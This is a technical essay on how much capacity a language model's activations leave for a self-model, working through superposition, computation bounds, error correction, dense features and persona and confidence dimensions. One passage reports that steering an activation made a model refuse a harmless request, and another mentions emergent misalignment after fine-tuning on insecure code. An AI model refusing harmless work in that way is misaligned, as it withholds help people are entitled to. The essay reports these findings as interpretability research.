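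A layer without superposition could convey 4,096 bits, more than four times the superposed layer's 950, if each coordinate had its own on-off feature and every combination were possible. But it could represent only 4,096 properties. In the superposed layer, each active feature represents one of a million possible properties and contributes roughly 15 of the 950 bits.

Superposition therefore changes what the state can represent but does not increase how much information it can hold. In the example, the layer can represent only a few dozen facts at any one token, and its self-description and its work on the text have to share that limit.

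In a real network, the number of features is unknown, and Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a way to estimate how many it effectively uses. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculate each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features have to share neurons. In toy models with known features, this measure correlated strongly (r = 0.94) with the true amount of superposition.

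F measures how many features the network uses overall, not how many are active at once. If a thousand features are active in turn, one at a time, F = 1,000 even though k is always 1. F also depends on how well the autoencoder has found the network's features.

Bereska and colleagues found no superposition in networks they trained on algorithmic tasks and compressed, since F never exceeded the number of neurons. They think this is probably because the inputs were not sparse. Compression alone therefore does not guarantee extra features. If the facts a network must represent about itself are not sparse either, superposition may not let it represent more of them.

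### The price of describing active features

If a self-model includes a second-order partner for every feature, the vocabulary doubles, but the limit on active features falls only from 62 to about 60. Half of those 60 are partners, which leaves 30 for everything else. Choosing 30 features from a million conveys about 490 bits, down from 950, and partners that are active exactly when their features are add no information.

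Making the partners weaker does not solve the problem. A half-strength partner adds a quarter as much interference variance to other readings, but its own signal is also halved. If 30 full-strength features had 30 half-strength partners instead of full-strength ones, the standard deviation of the interference would fall by a factor of about 1.3 while the partners' signal fell by a factor of 2, so reading the partners reliably would require more width than before.

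A selective self-description uses much less capacity. If three of the 62 active features describe the network, 59 remain for other content, and the choice of those 59 still conveys about 910 bits.

The three self-features may also remain readable when the rest of the state is too crowded to read in full. Li and colleagues analysed a layer that reads one group of features while the state carries others it does not read. All the active features contribute interference, but only the group being read determines the two square roots in the formula. For a group of 1,000 self-features with three active, the formula allows a total load of about 150. The figure is rough because the theorem is for large numbers of active features, but it shows why a small self-model can stay readable at loads where the full state cannot be read.

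Errors accumulate when monitors read other monitors through a chain of linear readouts. With 62 active features, the first reading has a typical error of 0.12. If a second monitor reads a copy of that value and adds its own independent error, the total is about 0.17, and a third brings it to 0.21. A threshold readout outputs only "on" or "off", so when that output is correct, the next monitor doesn't inherit the earlier error. Below the load limit, a network can therefore use threshold readouts to monitor its monitors without a steady loss of accuracy, though each level adds to the load.

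### Features that occur together

The read law for an arbitrary set of active features still applies when a second-order feature nearly always appears with its object. For random directions, the law is the same for any active set chosen without looking at the directions. A pair that regularly appears together does produce a fixed error, because its two directions overlap in the same way every time. That error is typically only about 0.016, and a small adjustment to the cutoff can remove it.

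Training might even turn the co-occurrence into an advantage. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) that interference between correlated features can help a network recover them. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together, the network can give them overlapping directions, so that each strengthens the other's signal.

They tested this with networks trained to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words, after removing very common ones such as prepositions. When the compressed state had 200 coordinates, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 coordinates but returned when they added weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The directions for the months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months in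 which they were common.

If the features rise and fall in only a few independent patterns, a layer can store those patterns and reconstruct the features from them. Interference then adds to each feature's signal in the right proportion. Prieto and colleagues also show that this arrangement needs smaller weights than one that keeps the features apart and filters out interference with a ReLU, which explains why weight decay favors it.

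In a smaller experiment with 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, the network made the most use of correlation when it had the fewest coordinates. It used the shared pattern with fewer than six coordinates, opposite pairs with six to ten, and a separate direction for each feature with twelve.

In the extreme case, a second-order feature is on exactly when its object is on. Suppose both are represented by the same vector, of length 0.71. When they are active, their contributions add up to 1.41, and each reading is 0.71 × 1.41, or 1. If every pair does this, a pair disturbs other readings only as much as one ordinary feature would, so adding the second-order features no longer doubles the load.

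This saving makes the two features indistinguishable to later layers, because "the text is French" and "the feature for French text is active" have the same direction and the same value. Prieto and colleagues note a similar loss in an earlier model of correlated pairs, where storing only the strongest patterns made the members of a pair indistinguishable.

A partner is useful only if it can sometimes differ from its object. Suppose the partner is inactive 5% of the time that its object is active. The network could use one shared direction for the usual case and a separate direction for the exceptions, which would raise the active load by about 5% instead of 100%. A later layer would read the partner by subtracting the exception signal from the shared one, with somewhat more noise. A second-order feature would then add to the load roughly in proportion to the new information it carries, so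 a detailed self-model need not halve the capacity left for other content.

Prieto and colleagues did not study second-order features, and their experiments do not show that a language model would learn this scheme. Their results also suggest how it could fail. A network that has to save space keeps the common patterns and loses the rare deviations from them, and Prieto and colleagues point out that interference helps less when a new input breaks the correlations in the training data. If a model's fluent answers are usually correct, a confidence feature that shares most of its direction with fluency would be high for a fluent wrong answer, when an accurate measure of confidence would be most useful.

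## What it costs to compute a self-description

A second-order feature is useful only if some layer switches it on at the right moments. The layer needs weights to do that, and weights are much scarcer than directions.

Storing a feature takes one direction in the residual stream. Computing it means detecting the condition it stands for and writing that direction into the stream. For example, a network could compute "I have just made an error" as the logical AND of two features it already has, "this sentence contains an error" and "I wrote this sentence". Much of the theory of computation in superposition concerns layers that compute more ANDs than they have neurons.

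### Counting the settings of a network

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ parameters (its adjustable weights and constants) and √(m′ log m′) neurons to compute m′ features in superposition. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, whereas the number of features it can store grows exponentially with n.

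The proof works by counting functions. In the simplest case, a network has to rearrange m features so that each input feature activates one particular output feature.

1. There are m! possible arrangements, and each is a different function.
2. One setting of the parameters can carry out only one of these functions, so a network that can learn any of them needs at least m! settings.
3. B bits distinguish at most 2^B settings, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is roughly m log₂ m.
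4. An n-by-n matrix has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n² must be at least on the order of m log m.

Three features have six arrangements, which takes three bits, since two bits distinguish only four settings. A million features take about 18.5 million bits.

The same reasoning covers ANDs, because a network can assign a given set of ANDs to its outputs in m′! different orders. Requiring a particular order hardly matters in the running example, because a million features form about 500 billion pairs, and just choosing which million of those pairs to compute takes at least 19 million bits. Adler and Shavit also allow the network to be wrong on a fixed share of inputs. They then count only functions that differ on too many inputs for errors to make one look like another. With ordered outputs, the bound keeps the same form.

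### The ceiling at width 4,096

For n = 4,096, n² is 16.8 million. Dividing by the logarithm of n gives 1.4 million in base 2 or 2 million with natural logarithms, so the upper limit is on the order of one or two million features per layer.

The formula leaves out constants, which could change the ceiling in a real model. An MLP layer of the usual proportions has 134 million weights rather than 16.8 million. Even at one bit per weight, those weights are enough to specify an arrangement of about six million features.

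But no one has shown that a layer can reach the ceiling. Adler and Shavit's construction needs about √m′ · log m′ neurons, so this width allows on the order of 100,000 features. The construction assumes that only two input features are active at once. For v active features, the required width grows by a factor of v·2^v·log m, which makes it impractical for the 62 active features that can be read reliably in the example.

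Computing a thousand self-features would use less than a tenth of one percent of the ceiling. If each of the million features had a second-order partner with its own rule for when to switch on, computing the partners would use half or more of it. Computing a separately chosen feature for each of the 500 billion pairs would take about four million neurons, so a self-model that records every relation between two active features is not feasible.

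Some self-features would need more than a single AND. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found that how many small networks fit into one large one depends on their total parameter count, not their neuron count. By that measure, a thousand monitoring circuits with 10,000 parameters each would take up about 7% of one MLP layer, before any overhead.

### Computing every pair at once

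A neuron can compute the AND of two on-off features by adding them, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. The result is 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion neurons, but Hänni, Mendel and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer when the inputs are sparse (*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, 2024).

In this construction, each neuron receives a random selection of the features and subtracts 1 from their sum, so its output is positive only if at least two are active. To read the AND of features A and B, a later layer averages the outputs of the neurons that receive both. Suppose there are ten such neurons, and each also receives any other given feature with a probability of one in ten.

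| Active features | How many of the ten neurons respond | Reading for "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 1 |
| A and C | about 1 | about 0.1 |
| C and D | about 0.1 on average | about 0.01 |

The average separates the true pair from the others, although each neuron takes part in many pairs. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer of width about √m, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the permitted error, can make every pair readable in this way, even if the m features are in superposition. The number of active features must stay fixed as m grows.

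For a million features, √m is only 1,000. This is consistent with the ceiling, which limits a network's ability to choose among many different functions, because "compute every pair" is a single function. Hänni and colleagues proved that random weights can compute it if the layer is wide enough. The later layers then need their own weights to pick out each pair they use.

The theorem also guarantees nothing at the example's size. Its construction connects each neuron to each feature with probability log²m/√d, which is about 3 for a million features and 4,096 neurons. A probability cannot exceed 1, so with this many features the construction is only defined at widths above about 36,000.

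If random weights can make pairs readable, a probe's ability to read a feature is weak evidence that the network uses it. A researcher could train a probe to detect "there is an error and I wrote it" in a network where no later layer responds to that combination. Hänni and colleagues give the same warning about probes in general.

### Copying and direct reading

Adler and Shavit's theorem applies to networks that must be able to take on any function in a large family, so it sets no minimum size for a network that computes one particular function. Copying a whole vector and rotating it are both single functions with short descriptions. Shifting every coordinate along by one place, for example, is a rotation that moves all million features to new directions.

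A rotation takes little computation because it doesn't allow a separate choice for each feature. Once a matrix fixes what happens to 4,096 independent feature directions, it also fixes what happens to the other 996,000 or so.

Adding a copy of the state to the same stream adds no information. If x is the state and R is a rotation, the stream now holds x + Rx, and each feature's new direction is the sum of its old direction and the rotated one. A later layer can compute nothing from this sum that it could not compute from x. A copy becomes useful once the original has changed, because it then records an earlier state. A transformer already has such records, since attention can read the vectors at earlier token positions.

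A network often doesn't need a copy of a feature, because later layers can read the original directly. For example, a layer that has to behave differently when the feature for French text is active can read that feature. So a network does not need a million second-order features just to make its active features available to its other parts.

A feature for Paris may be active because the user just mentioned Paris or because the model is about to answer "Paris". Direct reading gives the same result in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the content is the network's own. It also doesn't show when the feature became active, or whether it came from evidence, a guess or outside interference. The residual stream is the sum of what every layer has added, with no record of which layer added what.

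A network could represent these facts with tags for ownership, time and source, each combined with the feature it describes. Giving 1,000 important features three possible tags each would take 3,000 ANDs, about 0.2% of the ceiling. Doing the same for all one million features would take three million ANDs, which exceeds the ceiling. A layer also needs information from which to compute the tags. The chat format shows who is speaking, but a layer can tag a guess differently from a well-supported conclusion only if earlier computation left some trace of the difference.

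### Whether errors must compound

With linear readouts, dense superposition does make each further level of self-monitoring less accurate. Hänni and colleagues note that the error may even grow exponentially with the number of layers when each layer computes new features from the previous layer's outputs. They solve this with error-correction layers, which push each reading back towards 0 or 1 before the next computation.

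Two neurons can do this for a single feature. If r is the reading, let the output be

ReLU(2r − 0.5) − ReLU(2r − 1.5)

A reading of 0.1 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1. Any reading below 0.25 or above 0.75 is corrected exactly, so the next layer starts without the earlier error.

Two neurons per feature would be far too many for a million features. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer of width d can correct errors in about d^1.5 on-off features in superposition, again ignoring logarithmic factors. A network that alternates these layers with computing layers can carry out very long calculations correctly on all but a negligible share of inputs.

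At d = 4,096, d^1.5 is about 262,000, roughly a quarter of the example's vocabulary. For a million features, the theorem's sufficient width is about 10,000 times the square of the number of active features, or almost 40 million with 62 active. A smaller width may also be enough. The result shows that correction in superposition is possible, but not that a network of ordinary width can do it for everything it represents.

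A small self-model needs far fewer neurons. 1,000 self-features would take 2,000 of the 16,384 neurons in the example's MLP layer, even if each feature had two dedicated neurons. The objection is therefore much stronger against a network that monitors all its features than against one that monitors a few.

Correction roughly doubles the number of layers, and it can make a large error worse. If interference pushes an inactive feature's reading to 0.8, the two-neuron formula outputs 1, and later layers receive no indication of the error.

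The correction also destroys graded information. A confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.7 after one correction, 0.9 after two and 1 after three. A network could preserve some detail with several on-off features, such as "more than 50% sure" and "more than 75% sure", but each adds to the vocabulary. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may use graded or dense features, which their theory does not cover.

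A language model can also avoid some of the build-up of interference by writing a conclusion down. A token is one definite word or piece of a word, so when the model reads it back, the interference in the state that produced it is gone, though the conclusion may still be wrong.

### Whether training finds these solutions

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced a network that seemed to show that training can find them. Its 50 neurons appeared to compute 100 functions, each the ReLU of one sparse input. Its average loss per feature was below 0.0833, which is what a network would get by computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest.

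In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the design. The network passed its inputs through random, slightly overlapping directions, which had the same effect as adding a small mixture of the other inputs to each target. When they removed the mixture, the network no longer beat the simple solution on sparse inputs. When they took a network trained with the mixture and continued training it without the mixture, its loss immediately rose to that of the simple solution. The original network had gained its advantage by fitting the mixture, not by computing extra ReLUs.

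In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) kept the clean task but changed the loss from the usual squared error (L²) to the fourth power of the error (L⁴). Heimersheim had also worked on the critique.

The change matters because L⁴ penalizes large errors more heavily. Suppose ignoring a feature gives an error of 1, and sharing neurons gives every feature an error of 0.8.

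| Solution | Average L² loss | Average L⁴ loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute half the features perfectly, ignore the rest | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share neurons among all the features | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Under L², the network does better by ignoring half the features, and under L⁴ it does better by sharing its capacity among all of them. The trained networks followed this pattern. With L², they learned 50 functions and ignored the other 50. With L⁴, they learned all 100 about equally well, and the solution that ignores half of them had 28 times the loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim got similar results with every exponent above 2 that they tried.

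They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. When they moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the other feature in every case they tested. The computed values are systematically too low, because smaller outputs leak less into the inactive features. These results are good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the network had only two features per neuron and about two features active at a time.

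*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found the same contrast across 400 small networks. L² training left some features that no weighted sum with a cutoff could reliably recover. After L⁴ training, every feature could be recovered even in the worst case, with about four features active at once in the narrowest networks and about ten in networks of width 400.

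The circuit a network learns depends on its task as well as its loss. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute every pairwise AND, and the networks learned dense circuits instead of the ones in the theoretical constructions. However, Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their mechanisms in small trained networks, where both inputs of an AND are routed to a set of neurons reserved for that output. These toy results don't show which kind of solution language models reach, because language models learn by predicting the next token, not by minimising L² or L⁴ error on a list of known features.

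Borobia and colleagues also measured 40 sets of directions taken from published models, most of them sparse-autoencoder dictionaries. In every set, the directions interfered with one another more than random directions would. The worst-placed feature became unrecoverable with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random set of the same size. Load limits based on random directions may therefore be too high for the worst-placed features in a real model.

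### Signs of error correction in language models

A network that computes in superposition has to respond to its features while damping the interference between them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for this behaviour in six language models. They pushed the residual stream in an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how much a late layer changed. Small pushes had almost no effect, but larger ones changed the late layer.

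They then compared pushes along a single candidate feature, such as wealth or gender, with pushes along a mixture of two. They had found each candidate by averaging the differences between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They summarised the comparison with an exponent, p, which is 2 if only the overall size of a push matters and higher if the model is more sensitive to individual features than to mixtures of them.

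In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for these candidate features and about 2.0 for random directions. Differences between the activations for randomly paired texts also gave about 2.0, so using real activation differences doesn't alone explain the higher value. Candidate features also had values above 2 in the other five models. As the researchers rotated the candidates towards random directions, p fell steadily to 2.

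The effect is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger than a push along either one to overcome the network's resistance. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4, which raises the difference to 12 to 15%. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their language-model figure is probably too low because the candidate directions only approximate the model's real features. They also accept that the resistance to small pushes could be a general robustness, in which layers return unusual states to the ordinary range, rather than correction of individual features.

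In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a general process in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They compared activations from real text with artificial ones that had the same average and the same correlations between coordinates. Real activations usually grew moderately in length as they passed through a layer, while artificial ones often shrank. After more layers, the artificial activations began to grow like real ones, which suggests that the network had moved them into a region more typical of real activations.

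Finlayson and colleagues also found that the layers usually stretched the space in a zone between two activations from real text, which moved states on either side of the zone further apart. They generally found no such zone between artificial activations. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusing and complying had separate regions, and moving the activation at one token position into the refusal region was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

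This kind of correction could protect a self-description if it is among the distinctions the layers preserve. It could also make self-monitoring harder. If something disturbs the network's state and the next few layers push it back towards an ordinary one, a monitor in a later layer may detect little trace. Neither study tested features about the model itself, so it is unclear which effect is larger for such features.

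## Self-relevant states that are always active

Superposition relies on features being inactive most of the time, but much of what a network might track about itself is always active. A language model always has some degree of confidence in its next word, a position in its task, a current topic and a role. A feature for the model's role would add to the number of active features on every token, unlike a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which does so only when the text involves the bridge. The objection is that superposition is least useful for the states that matter most to a self-model.

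Language models have features that are active on a large share of tokens. How much they weaken the case for a self-model depends on how many there are and how the network stores them.

### Dense features in Gemma 2 2B

Sparse autoencoders usually contain some entries that are active on 10 to 50% of tokens, even though their training discourages this. It was unclear whether these entries were a fault of the training procedure or reflected something in the model. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues investigated this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), using Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model with 26 layers and a width of 2,304. They called an entry dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens.

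Their main test was to remove the dense directions and see whether dense entries came back.

1. They trained an autoencoder on the model's last layer and identified its dense entries.
2. They erased the part of each activation that lay in the subspace spanned by those entries' directions.
3. They trained a new autoencoder on what remained.

The new autoencoder had almost no dense entries. When the researchers instead erased the directions of an equal number of non-dense entries, dense entries appeared as before. They got the same results with a dictionary twice as large, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense entries. If the training procedure alone produced dense entries, it should have produced them again in step 3, so the result suggests that dense entries come from the model.

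Dense entries, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens, also tend to form pairs with nearly opposite directions. An autoencoder entry cannot be negative, so two entries are needed to represent a quantity that can vary in either direction from a midpoint. Each pair encodes one line in the activation space. Either entry may be off at a given token, but the state always has a position along that line.

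Sun and colleagues plot the percentage of entries that are dense at each layer, but don't list counts. The plot's scale runs from 0.01% to 2%, or about 2 to 330 of the 16,384 entries in each layer's dictionary. Two other results give estimates of about 105 and 123 dense entries for the last layer, where one group of 21 makes up 20% of the dense entries and another of about 49 makes up 40%.

| Layers | Number of dense entries | What the identified ones mostly track |
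|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Brief rises near the 10% threshold | Position in the text, type of word |
| 5–23 | Nearly constant | Position at first, then the current topic |
| 24–25 | Rises, to about 105–123 at layer 25 | The model's next output |

If all the dense entries in the last layer were paired, they would encode 50 to 60 lines, or 2 to 3% of the model's width. Without any pairing, they would span at most about 5%.

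### What the dense features track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense entries into classes with automated tests, but they could explain fewer than half of them.

| Class | What the entries track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text |
| Context-binding | Which of a text's topics the current passage is about |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the choice of token, some of which regulate entropy |
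| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful word | Whether the current token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most |

The nullspace class matters here because of entropy, which is low when the model gives one next token nearly all the probability and high when it spreads probability over many. A direction that tracks entropy could serve as an always-active signal of confidence.

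After the last layer, the model divides its state vector by the vector's length, then converts the result into a score for each possible token. Some directions hardly affect any of the scores directly, but they affect them indirectly by changing the length. Suppose the state has two coordinates and only the first directly affects the scores. Dividing (3, 0) by its length gives (1, 0), while dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the gap between two tokens' scores is three times the first coordinate, it falls from 3 to 1.8, and the probability of the favoured token falls from 95% to 86%. The second coordinate makes the model's output less certain without favouring either token.

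Sun and colleagues found evidence of this mechanism in Gemma. They removed the information along one nullspace direction at a time and measured the change in entropy, using 50 randomly chosen entries as a control. Some directions had a much larger effect than the controls, and one had an especially large effect. The activity of that entry and its opposite correlated strongly with the model's output entropy, and removing the pair lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when they held the size correction fixed, as expected if the pair acts by changing the size of the state. Other nullspace directions had almost no effect on entropy, so nullspace directions as a class are not a confidence signal.

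The context-binding entries appear mainly in the middle layers and stay active over long stretches of text. Their apparent meaning changes from one text to another. In an article about a casino, one entry was active on facts about the casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another article, the same pair separated healthcare from remarks at a press conference.

To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues had it continue texts of at least 400 tokens, first without intervention and then while pushing its state towards one entry or the other. Another language model judged which entry's earlier passages each continuation resembled. When pushing changed the verdict, the change was in the intended direction in 81.5% of cases for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for one in layer 12. If the direction of the push made no difference, the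 figure should be about 50%.

In the casino article, pushing towards one entry produced a paragraph about who owned the casino, and pushing towards the other produced one about talks with potential buyers. For the 11 best-scoring pairs, the judge found only 2 to 5% of such continuations unclear when it compared them with passages from the same text. The figure rose to 53 to 80% when it compared them with passages from other texts that had activated the same entries.

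One explanation is that each pair acts as a register whose meaning depends on the text. If so, the model needs few dimensions to track the current topic, because a single line can separate two topics in any text as long as the model stores their content elsewhere, such as at earlier tokens. Sun and colleagues could not rule out that the entries instead have a fixed meaning too abstract for the judge to recognise.

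### Whether the model uses them as self-knowledge

The case for self-relevance is strongest for the entropy directions, because entropy is a property of the model's own output. The alphabet entries also concern what the model is about to write. Position and topic become self-relevant when the model is writing an answer, because they describe its progress through that answer. Whether the current word is a noun has no special connection to the model.

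A direction can be related to the model's state without being self-knowledge. Like the assistant feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the entropy direction may only set a state, with no other part of the model using it as information about that state.

The entropy pair's location is also a problem. The researchers studied it at layer 25, the last layer, which is followed only by the size correction and the scoring of tokens. No later layer can use the signal, for example to express doubt. Attention can't retrieve it at later tokens either, since no layer takes the last layer's output as its input. The signal can affect later processing only through the token the model chooses.

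The context-binding directions are in the middle of the network, so later layers can use them, and steering them changes the text. But we would expect the same steering results if the directions represented the document's topic and nothing about the model.

Sun and colleagues were not testing self-knowledge, and they are cautious about how they classify dense entries. They suspect that some are noisy combinations of sparse features. Because dense entries are often active together, the autoencoder may also have learned mixtures of the model's real quantities. Most of their interpretation concerns one model and one dictionary size per layer.

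### The price of fifty always-active signals

Suppose the example network (width 4,096, limit of about 62 active features) has 50 signals about itself that are active on every token. Each signal could have its own dimension, perpendicular to all the other features, or the signals could stay in superposition with the other features.

| | Own dimensions | In superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions set aside | 50 (1.2%) | None |
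| Other features that can be active | about 61 | about 12 |
| Information in the choice of those features | about 940 bits | about 210 bits |

If the signals have their own dimensions, 4,046 dimensions remain for the million sparse features, and the load limit falls by about one. If the signals are stored in superposition instead, they take up 50 of the 62 places on every token, and the network loses more than three quarters of the information it could convey about anything else.

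We can use the same numbers to estimate roughly when a feature should have its own dimension. A load of 62 in 4,096 dimensions leaves about 66 dimensions per active feature. A feature that is active on a fraction p of tokens therefore uses about 66p dimensions on average if it stays in superposition, compared with one if it has its own. The two are equal when p is about 1.5%, and every feature above the 10% threshold for density is far past that point.

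Leaving the signals in superposition can cause less interference than the table suggests. A signal with the same strength on every token carries no information, and its interference is constant, so later layers can subtract it. Only variation in a signal causes unpredictable interference. If each of the 50 signals varied uniformly between 0 and 1, their variation would cause about as much interference as four ordinary features.

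However, these weaker signals would be hard to read. Their typical variation is 0.29, and the interference from 62 active features is about 0.12, so the error would be about 40% of the variation that a later layer needs to detect. Making the signals stronger would reduce the relative error, but the interference they cause would grow with the square of their strength. A cutoff cannot remove the error from a graded signal such as confidence. A signal with its own dimension avoids this error and does not interfere with the sparse features.

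Training could plausibly produce this arrangement. In the toy models, the other directions moved away from a feature as it became more frequent. In Gemma, the subspace spanned by the most active dense entries stays much the same from layer 10 to layer 22, as it would if the model reserved those dimensions. But Sun and colleagues did not measure whether sparse features avoid that subspace, so they have not shown that the dimensions are reserved.

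Autoencoders provide a practical example of the saving. Large language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few tokens. These can place up to 99.9% of a layer's variation along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders that could use 64 entries per token. In three models, about 63 of the 64 entries used at the affected tokens partly shared this direction.

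When Delisle and Tan gave the direction a coefficient of its own, the autoencoder reconstructed the rest of the state more accurately in every model, with improvements of 0.8 to 33.9%. Most of the improvement remained in the four models where they also removed one ordinary entry to keep the total at 64. These results show how much capacity a sparse code can waste on a dominant signal that needs only one number, though they concern the autoencoder's capacity, not the network's.

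### A few summaries or a full copy

If each always-active signal has its own dimension, the share of the network's width that the signals take up is proportional to their number. The network could store a second value for each of the 50 signals, such as how reliable the first value is, and still use only 2.4% of its width. But 2,048 signals would take up half the width, and a copy of a state with 4,096 independently varying coordinates would take up all of it.

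Superposition cannot reduce the number of coordinates that always-active states need, since even the toy networks represented only one always-active feature per coordinate. The bandwidth argument therefore rules out a faithful copy of a dense state, but not a few dozen summaries.

A few dozen numbers also cannot represent the whole state. Delisle and Tan found that, after setting aside the dominant direction, 64 active entries left 12 to 33% of the remaining variation unexplained. Any fixed set of 64 directions did worse than the autoencoder, which could choose a different 64 entries for each token from a dictionary of thousands. A self-model with 50 fixed summaries would therefore miss a good deal of what is happening in the layer, although it might still contain the facts that matter for a particular decision.

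### How many dimensions persona and confidence occupy

The figure of 50 signals is only an assumption, but several groups have measured how many dimensions particular self-relevant states take up. The best measurements for the model's role come from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three language models play 275 roles, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role. For each role, they averaged the activations over all the answer tokens, then looked for the directions along which the roles' averages differed most.

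According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a later discussion of these results, 70% of the differences were accounted for by 4 directions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. The method allowed for much larger numbers, because hundreds of averages can differ along hundreds of directions. However, accounting for the remaining 30% would take more directions, and averaging over whole answers hides anything that changes from token to token.

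In all three models, the main direction separated roles like the default assistant from more fantastical ones. When Lu and colleagues pushed a model away from the assistant end, it more readily took on another identity. The model's position along this direction also moved during ordinary conversations, especially when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked the model to reflect on its own processes. The role signal therefore varies enough to carry information, but these experiments, like those on entropy, don't show that the model uses the signal to determine its role.

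*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts dimensions differently, using the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each direction. Three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because most of the variation lies along one of them. In a Qwen3 model of width 4,096, fine-tuning on insecure code reduced this ratio for a set of prompted personas, especially near the output. The number of dimensions a persona occupies therefore depends on training as well as width.

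*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports that just two directions account for 59% of the variation among 385 personality trait directions in a 3,584-dimensional space. These two directions roughly correspond to intellectual competence and warmth, which also organise human impressions of personality. This shows how the model represents traits in general, which may have little to do with how it represents itself.

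The closest measurement to confidence is of whether an answer is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models correct and incorrect answers to the same questions and tried to use the models' activations to tell the answers apart. Detection worked best with 2 to 8 dimensions and got worse with more. In a separate test, they swapped parts of the state between correct and incorrect answers and found at most five dimensions that changed the model's judgement.

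The researchers supplied those answers, so the signal may not be the model's confidence in its own answers. The signal also varied with the subject matter. A detector trained on one set of questions performed close to chance on others, although training on several sets restored much of its accuracy. If the model uses different directions for different kinds of question, a general confidence signal could take up more dimensions than appeared in any one of these tests.

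Uncertainty may also have several forms. *U-Space* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, and represents them as the four corners of a three-dimensional shape. The three dimensions follow from the choice of four categories, so they do not show that uncertainty has only three. Models also appear to represent their actual accuracy and stated confidence separately. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), the ten-dimensional subspaces that best predicted each were almost as far apart as random ones.

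| State | Basis of the count | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Role | 70% of the differences between roles | 4 to 19 |
| Personality traits | 59% of the differences between traits | 2 |
| Correctness of an answer | Best detection | 2 to 8 |
| Kind of uncertainty | Four chosen categories | 3 |
| Stated confidence | Size chosen for the comparison | 10 |

The highest figures add up to 42, about 1% of a width of 4,096. The counts come from different models and use different standards, so the total is not an estimate for any single model. Even if every count were several times too low, these states would still fit in a small part of the network.

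Lu and colleagues found that the persona directions accounted for 19 to 34% of all the variation in activations in ordinary chat responses. Either a model's role has a very large effect on its state, or these directions also carry other information. In the second case, a later layer that reads the role would pick up interference from that information, and the neat separation assumed in the calculation for 50 signals would not hold.

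Confidence may not need to be active at every token. *The Value Axis* (2026) cites evidence that models store a representation of confidence at tokens near the answer and retrieve it when they have to state how confident they are. A model that does this can keep the information available throughout a conversation, while the confidence feature adds to the number of active features at only a few tokens.

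## Networks that learn to predict themselves

The calculations so far treat the network's state as fixed and estimate how much self-description fits beside it, but training can also change the state. If a network's activity becomes more regular, a shorter description can cover it, and the self-model needs less of the width.

### Why self-prediction rewards predictability

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested whether networks become simpler when they have to predict their own activations. They trained ordinary classifiers with an auxiliary task, a second objective alongside the main one. The final layer received extra outputs, one for each neuron in a chosen part of the network, and each output had to match its neuron's activation on the current input. The total loss was

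L = w_c L_c + (w_s/n) Σ(âᵢ − aᵢ)²

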